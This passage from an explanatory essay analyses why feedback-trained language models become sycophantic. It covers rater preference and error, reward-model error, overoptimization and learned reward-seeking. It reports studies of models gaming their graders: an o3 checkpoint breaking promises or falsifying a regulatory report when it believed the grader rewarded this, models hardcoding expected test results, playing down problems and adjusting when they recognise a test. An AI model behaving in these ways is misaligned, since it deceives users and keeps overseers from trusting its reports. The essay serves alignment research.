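The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often when given documents in which OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty as it had before it was given any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

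This evidence comes from a single training run, with an automated grader and mostly short coding tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't check. Still, the five sources concern only which answers earned reward, and this evidence adds the possibility that a policy also learned something general from earning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, gives a small example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The model could have made that particular mistake without having been rewarded for it before.

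A sycophantic policy could work the same way. It may have a habit of flattery that was rewarded on similar prompts, or it may have learned that its raters like flattery. Removing the flattering examples from the preference data might weaken the habit without changing what the policy has learned about its raters, especially if its pretraining data also described them.

The o3 experiments didn't measure sycophancy. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the method could be used to do so, but the team hadn't explored such uses much. Researchers could teach one copy of a chat model that raters reward agreement while users want to be corrected, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy endorsed false beliefs much more often, the model would be acting on what it had learned about raters. If the two copies behaved alike,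 habit would be a more likely explanation, provided both had applied what they learned. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall the planted facts when asked directly but still fail to apply them in a task.

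## Can the causes be separated at all?

All these tests assume that the causes of a failure can be told apart. There are several reasons to doubt this, and one applies even to a single rater choosing between two answers.

### Odd preferences and mistakes

Suppose a rater chooses the fingernail answer that agrees with the myth, then switches to the correction after reading a fact-check. Two explanations fit these choices. The more obvious one is that the rater wants accurate answers and had believed the myth. The other is that the rater makes no mistakes and just likes to side with whatever they read last.

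Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such alternatives always exist. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into choices and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. Any $R$ is compatible with this behaviour, because the planner could ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any preference without assumptions about the planner.

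In a small example, two opposite preferences lead to the same choice:

| Rater | Value of correction | Value of agreeing answer | Rule for choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants accuracy and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the higher value | Correction |
| Wants inaccuracy and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take the lower value | Correction |

A rater's choices stay the same if we reverse both the preference and the rule that turns it into choices. Observing the rater in more situations, including after a fact-check, therefore can't distinguish the original preference and rule from the reversed pair.

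Simplicity gives little reason to reject the second description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and reversing two signs makes that program only slightly longer. Some absurd descriptions, such as one of a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, are probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic description has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last part of the argument is informal, since nobody has precisely defined a realistic description.

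Another of their examples comes close to the informed-rater test. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. To find out which, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would still be relying on what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

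The informed-rater test assumes that raters usually choose the answer that serves their aims, and that a fact-check changes their beliefs but not their aims. These assumptions are fairly modest, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) needed similar ones to infer people's biases from their behaviour. Assuming that a person plans the same way across tasks was not enough, so the researchers also assumed that the person plans close to optimally. Such assumptions don't always have to be exact. Lang and colleagues proved that when raters' feedback contains enough information to determine their values, small errors in what we assume they believed cause only small errors in the values we infer.

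Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers, then in 200 trials showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. Participants saw only one answer when explaining their choice, so some may have forgotten which one they had picked. Even so, a rater's explanation is weak evidence of whether they noticed a flaw when they chose.

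### How informed is fully informed?

A rater preference is, by definition, one the rater still holds when fully informed of the flaw. This definition is easy to apply to a wrong date, since the rater either knows about the error or doesn't, but with flattery it is harder to say when the rater knows enough.

How much disagreement is attributed to rater error rather than rater preference depends on how much raters are told and how long they reflect, and no amount of either is obviously right. Suppose 30% of raters choose a flattering review of a weak business plan over a candid one. The share falls to 20% after they read a list of the plan's weaknesses, and to 12% after they also learn that the model praises every plan. A researcher who stops at the list will attribute 10 points to error and 20 to preference, while one who continues to the second step will attribute 18 to error and 12 to preference.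 If the share then rises to 16% after a week's reflection, the raters may have understood something new, or they may have come to value encouragement more.

A rater may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers think the first rater had no real opinion and the second formed one while answering.

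These are extreme cases. In another dataset, people rated the harmfulness of pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, and 71% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. But the inconsistency was partly systematic. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

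If raters form a preference while they judge, a fact-check may help create the preference it was supposed to reveal. A differently worded fact-check might then produce a different "informed" preference.

### What a split vote can hide

The causes are also harder to tell apart when developers pool labels from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States.

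Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users worse off by one unit of value each and the other 20% better off by twenty. The average benefit is $0.2\times20-0.8\times1=3.2$, but 80% of users vote against mentioning it, so a reward model trained on these votes learns to penalize mentioning it. Every user judged their own interests correctly, and the reward model learned the votes. Yet someone who dismisses the minority's votes as noise will blame rater error, and someone who expects the reward to measure average benefit will blame the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

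The same confusion can arise when raters follow different instructions. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 3.7% of prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Judged by the harmlessness raters' standard, the model trained on both seems to have a serious reward-model error, but it learned from two groups who were answering different questions.

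Even a simple 50–50 vote has several possible explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous votes can't distinguish them, but that two additional measurements can:

| Explanation for a 50–50 vote | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with themselves | Rater abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses erratically | 50% | 50% | 0% |
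| Two camps with firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

To see why repeated labels help, score each choice as $+1$ or $-1$ and let $m$ be a rater's average over many repetitions. Two independent choices by raters with averages $m$ and $m'$ differ with probability $(1-mm')/2$. Averaging over raters gives

$$P(\text{different raters disagree})-P(\text{same rater disagrees})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{2}.$$

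The gap therefore measures lasting differences between raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that standard methods can't reliably use anonymous labels to estimate how much preferences vary, but they can make that estimate if pairs of labels come from the same person.

The remedies differ too, since more labels average out erratic choices, while lasting disagreement may call for different answers for different users. However, repeated labels don't separate rater preference from rater error. If half the raters believe a myth, they will repeat the same mistake. Raters who remember their first choice will also look more consistent than they are.

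A close vote can also hide a large difference in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a rater's choice as

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better one answer would seem after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and $\eta$ is a habitual leaning, such as towards familiar formats. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) With no habitual leaning, a small difference that everyone notices ($\Delta=0.2$, $\beta=1$) and a large one that raters mostly overlook ($\Delta=2$, $\beta=0.1$) both produce a 55% vote.

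Uneven attention can even make a reward model rank two answers in the opposite order from the raters it learned from. Suppose A is an excellent but technical answer, B is a mediocre plain one and C is a bad plain one. Because A is hard to judge, raters choose it over B only 52% of the time, and over C only 52% of the time, while they choose B over C 70% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of every possible comparison ranks answers by their average win rate. A's average is 52% and B's is $(48+70)/2=59\%$, so the reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A.

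This counts as reward-model error because the reward model disagrees with most raters. But collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix it, whereas helping raters understand A would, even though that is the usual remedy for rater error.

### Changing the gold standard

Whether a failure counts as overoptimization depends on which gold standard researchers choose. Suppose a developer has two groups of raters judge answers from three points in a training run.

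| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary raters' approval | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| Informed raters' approval | 55% | 61% | 48% |

Whether this is overoptimization depends on which raters are the gold standard. It clearly is if the standard is the informed raters, because quality rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps going up, but if the standard is the ordinary raters, the policy is exploiting rater error instead. The comparison of ordinary and informed raters suggested earlier avoids this ambiguity only because it treats ordinary raters as the standard for overoptimization.

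In a similar case, Wu trained reward models on data with up to half the labels randomly swapped, then used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard. With half the labels swapped, the damaged model's score for the chosen answer necessarily rose with the number of answers to pick from, but the gold model's score didn't improve. Wu notes that this resembles overoptimization, although the cause here was the swapped labels.

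### When two causes work together

Even if everyone agrees on definitions and standards, the causes may not each contribute a separate amount to the failures. Suppose a team trains four versions of a model, one for each combination of labels with or without errors and weak or strong optimization, and measures how often each version fails.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
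| No label errors | 5% | 8% |
| Label errors | 5% | 40% |

Perhaps rater errors reward a persuasive kind of false answer that the SFT model rarely writes, so the policy learns to write it only under strong optimization.

The version with both problems fails 35 percentage points more often than the version with neither. Removing the label errors lowers its failure rate by 32 points, and weakening the optimization instead lowers it by 35. These reductions add up to 67 points, nearly twice the excess, because both include the same 32-point interaction. The interaction would remain on any other scale for the failure rate, since label errors have no effect under weak optimization and a large effect under strong optimization.

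The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives shares that do add up to 35. It averages each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Label errors add 0 points if they come first and 32 if they come second, so their share is 16. Strong optimization adds 3 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its share is 19.

Each of these numbers answers a different question:

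| Question | Label errors | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| How much would this problem add to a system with neither problem? | 0 | 3 |
| How much would removing it save in a system with both? | 32 | 35 |
| What is its share if we average over both orders? | 16 | 19 |

A team deciding what to fix needs the second row. If it used the Shapley share instead, it would expect correcting the labels to reduce the failure rate from 40% to 24%, when the rate would actually fall to 8%. The Shapley split is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict what either remedy would do. The subtraction in the first invented example, which assigned 25 points to rater error and 10 to reward-model error, has a related weakness because it added the sources in only one order.

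### Diagnosing relative to a change

Developers can often avoid these problems by asking how much a particular change would reduce a failure in a particular system, rather than how much of the failure is "really" due to rater error. In the example above, the answer might be that correcting the labels reduces the failure rate from 40% to 8% with these raters and strong optimization. Such a diagnosis specifies the starting point, the change, what stays fixed and how failure is measured.

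This can be enough to choose a remedy. If weakening the optimization also makes the model less helpful, correcting the labels may be the better choice even though it prevents slightly fewer failures. Once the labels are correct, weakening the optimization would lower the failure rate by only another 3 points. Even if a gradual fall in quality counts as overoptimization by one standard and rater error by another, the developer can still test earlier stopping and better-informed raters.

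Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give this reply a mathematical basis in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Often many reward functions fit the same data perfectly, so the data only partially identify the true one. They point out that this is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding ten points to every score doesn't change which policy is best.

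The same reasoning applies to explanations of raters' choices. When a rater switches answers after reading a fact-check, a developer who only wants fewer labels that favor false answers doesn't need to know whether the rater wanted accuracy or was siding with whatever they read last.

The reply fails when a developer relies on the diagnosis in a different system. A team that corrected the labels under weak optimization would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the errors were harmless under strong optimization too. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for reward functions inferred from demonstrations, which can fit perfectly in one environment and still be almost arbitrary in another where the same actions have different consequences. The two kinds of rater could also behave differently if the next fact-check contained a mistake. The rater who sides with the latest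 text would follow it, while the one who wants accuracy might check it against what they already knew.

The size of an effect can also be uncertain, because it may depend on what is assumed about raters' mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that when the strength of a preference is inferred from how often raters choose an answer, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes. If raters were perfectly consistent, their choices would show which answers they preferred but not by how much, and training with a KL penalty depends on the size of those differences.

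Measuring an effect also can't determine what should count as a failure. Suppose a penalty cuts flattery from 40% of answers to 5%. The penalty gives users what they wanted if they were looking for honest judgments and mistook the flattery for honesty, but it overrides their preference if they recognized the flattery and still preferred it. The measured effect is the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide, partly on ethical grounds, whose judgment to follow and how much users should know before their choice counts.

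## What does each diagnosis predict for more capable systems?

Two models can fail equally often today for different reasons, and making both more capable could worsen one failure and leave the other unchanged. The predictions below are for a model that is better than its raters at the task they judge, so it can write answers whose flaws they can't find. Each prediction depends on assumptions that may not hold.

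### Rater preference

If raters knowingly reward flattery, their labels should favour it about as much when the model improves, because even a weak model can flatter people who enjoy praise. This assumes that the weaker model already gives them what they like.

A stronger model may also be better at working out what each person likes. Suppose there are three kinds of flattery, and each user likes one and dislikes the other two. The right kind earns one point more than a candid answer, and the wrong kind earns one point less. A model that picks the right kind with probability $q$ gains

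$$q-(1-q)=2q-1.$$

A model that guesses is right a third of the time and loses a third of a point on average, so training discourages flattery. One that is right 80% of the time gains 0.6 points on average, so training encourages flattery even though users' preferences haven't changed.

Telling raters to put accuracy first should keep working while they can recognise flattery. Once they can't tell flattery from an honest judgment, they will still choose it even when they follow the instruction. The failure is then rater error, and raters need information more than new instructions.

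### Rater error

Rater error should grow as flaws become harder to see. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrates the problem with an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some have plans of their own, and some, whom Cotra calls sycophants, will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. The child can't reliably tell them apart because the adults understand the business and know what a child would like to hear.

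How much this matters depends on how often raters catch a flaw and how heavily they penalise it. Suppose a flawed answer scores one point above a sound one when the rater misses the flaw and four points below when the rater finds it. If raters find the flaw with probability $d$, its average lead is

$$(1-d)-4d=1-5d.$$

Training discourages the flaw as long as raters find it more than 20% of the time. The unaided readers in Saunders and colleagues' study found 27% of planted flaws, which would be enough here. If a better model's flaws were so hard to spot that readers found only 10% of them, the flawed answer would score half a point higher.

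Some researchers expect AI assistance to keep detection high enough. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) on the grounds that judging work is usually easier than producing it and that AI can help people judge. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this, since larger models wrote more helpful critiques even though their own answers were harder to criticise. But they found signs that large models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out.

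A high average detection rate may not be enough either. If assisted raters always catch nine kinds of flaw but always miss a tenth kind, their average detection rate across kinds is 90%, but training can still teach the policy the tenth kind. Assistance therefore has to keep pace with the policy on the flaws that are hardest to find. It also has to inform raters rather than merely persuade them, which proved difficult in earlier experiments when the AI was wrong.

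Checking answers against real outcomes or a reliable answer key doesn't depend on raters' ability, so this remedy should keep working longer as systems become more capable. It is much harder to apply to advice whose results take years to appear.

### Reward-model error

Larger reward models and more varied labels should reduce reward-model error on familiar kinds of answers, but the error may grow on unfamiliar ones, because a more capable policy can write things that no rater has judged. The prediction that error will fall overall therefore assumes that developers keep collecting labels on the new answers and that the reward model has the information it needs to judge them. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, for example, the reward model never saw the story, so a larger one still couldn't have checked a quotation against it.

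A more accurate reward model can also make a failure worse. Suppose raters choose a persuasive false answer 60% of the time, but the reward model predicts only 45%. This error favours the truth, giving the false answer a reward tilt of −0.20. If a better reward model learns the 60% rate exactly, the tilt becomes +0.41 and training encourages the false answer. More labels should remain a remedy only where raters can still judge the answers.

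### Overoptimization

Whether overoptimization gets worse depends on whether the amount of optimization grows faster than the quality of the reward. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, halving $b$ lets the policy use four times as much KL before quality falls. Halving $b$ therefore more than offsets a doubling of the KL, but not a tenfold increase. This assumes that the formula still describes systems far larger than those in the experiment.

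Stopping training sooner should keep working at any level of capability, as long as someone can tell when quality starts to fall. If even informed raters can't tell, the developer has to guess when to stop, and stopping cautiously means losing some of the benefit of training.

### Inherited behaviour

A more capable model doesn't automatically inherit more sycophancy. That depends on its pretraining and SFT data, which increasingly come from other models.

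Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic. Its developer uses the model's answers for SFT of the next model, and feedback training then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.5. Over four generations, the rate rises to 14%, 20%, 27% and 36%. No single round of feedback training looks alarming, and in every generation most of the sycophancy is already present after SFT. If each round had divided the odds by 1.5 instead, the rate would have fallen to about 2%. This assumes that nobody filters the answers between generations. Filtering should keep working as long as someone can recognise the sycophantic ones.

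What a model inherits also determines what reinforcement learning can strengthen. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training is proportional to

$$\pi\cdot\bar A,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour and $\bar A$ is their average advantage in reward. With the same advantage, a behaviour in one answer in ten gets a push 100 times as strong as one in a thousand. The researchers found that the SFT model was informative about later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could still change how common a behaviour was dramatically.

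Soubki and colleagues simulated a small policy with a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it accompanied bad ones. It couldn't spread at all if none of the available answers had it. Similarly, training can't reinforce convincing false proofs in a model too weak to write them. A stronger model may occasionally write one, which training can then reinforce, even if both models had equally clean data.

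### Failures that engineers can measure

Some of today's failures look like ordinary engineering faults, which developers can measure and train away. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives good evidence for this. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a target model. Each training run took about half an hour on one GPU. The agents worked on ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, one at a time.

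The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's general ability. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, developed less effective methods.

Fixes like these can work whatever caused the failure. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks measure them, and contrast them with tasks where people, whose judgment is flawed, would decide whether a fix had worked. Testing a method on a larger target model helps show whether it generalises, but the larger model isn't necessarily able to exploit flaws in the benchmark.

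People can therefore agree about present models and still disagree about later ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. According to the summary of Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

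### Learning to seek reward

In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, Christiano said he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This concern is more general than any one fault in the feedback. He also said that models can recognise tests and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a developer repairs the feedback and the failure then disappears in tests, the model might only have learned what the tests measure.

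Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations, including reward-seeking. The organisation's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists signs of it in current models, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program and playing down problems, but describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent.

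*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (types of training task together with their graders).

Some simple arithmetic gives the intuition. Suppose a developer divides $N$ training attempts equally among $E$ environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets $N/E$ attempts' worth of practice. If a fraction $c$ of the practice on a general strategy carries over between environments, that strategy gets

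$$\frac{N}{E}\big(1+c(E-1)\big).$$

With 10,000 attempts and $c=0.1$, the amounts are:

| Environments | Practice for a local habit | Practice for a general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,009 |

The amount of practice the general strategy gets rises from about twice as much to about a hundred times as much. But a commenter on an earlier model of the problem pointed out that the same is true of arithmetic or careful reading. Variety favours whatever transfers, and reward-seeking also has to earn more reward than the alternatives.

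That earlier model, from the blog post *Physics of RL*, divides a policy's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. In simulations with more environments, it could dominate even when it was initially rarer.

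The simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. They also assumed that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. The author calls this last assumption unrealistic but thinks it makes reward-seeking less likely to win. Another commenter objected that the model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking only adds a layer of reasoning on top of skills the policy needs anyway, it may not be worth learning.

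The policy's starting tendencies also matter. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers them together with the causes of selection. In its example, a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests and for a reward model's score. Reasoning about either part of the reward can become more common if it raises the total, but a pattern that was more likely before training starts with an advantage.

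All five sources can contribute to reward-seeking. Rater preferences, rater errors and reward-model errors can each make seeking reward score higher than doing the task well. How varied the training is may then determine whether the policy learns a separate trick for each fault in the reward or a general habit of looking for faults. Pretraining can teach the policy what a grader is, and stronger optimization gives the habit more time to spread.

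Suppose raters miss errors in both legal and medical answers, but training includes only legal questions. A policy that has learned a trick only for legal questions may mislead people about law but answer medical questions honestly. A reward-seeker that knows what medical raters overlook could mislead them on the first medical question it gets. Fixing the legal ratings should help in both cases, but the reward-seeker would still exploit errors in the medical ratings.

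Reward-seeking isn't always harmful. If the policy believes that its grader wants honest answers, it may give them, as the late o3 checkpoint studied by Højmark and colleagues mostly did when documents described such a grader. *Physics of RL* makes a similar point in its comments, that a reward-seeker in an unfamiliar situation might try to work out what a good reward model would reward. Its good behaviour would then depend on what it believed about the grader, which developers would have to check separately.

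Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher posting as vigji compared OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not replicate the o3 result. Because o3 and OLMo 3 differ in many ways, including their training, this doesn't show whether the variety of training environments was the reason. A direct test would train several copies of one checkpoint with the same amount of reinforcement learning but different numbers of environments, then measure how far each sides with its grader.
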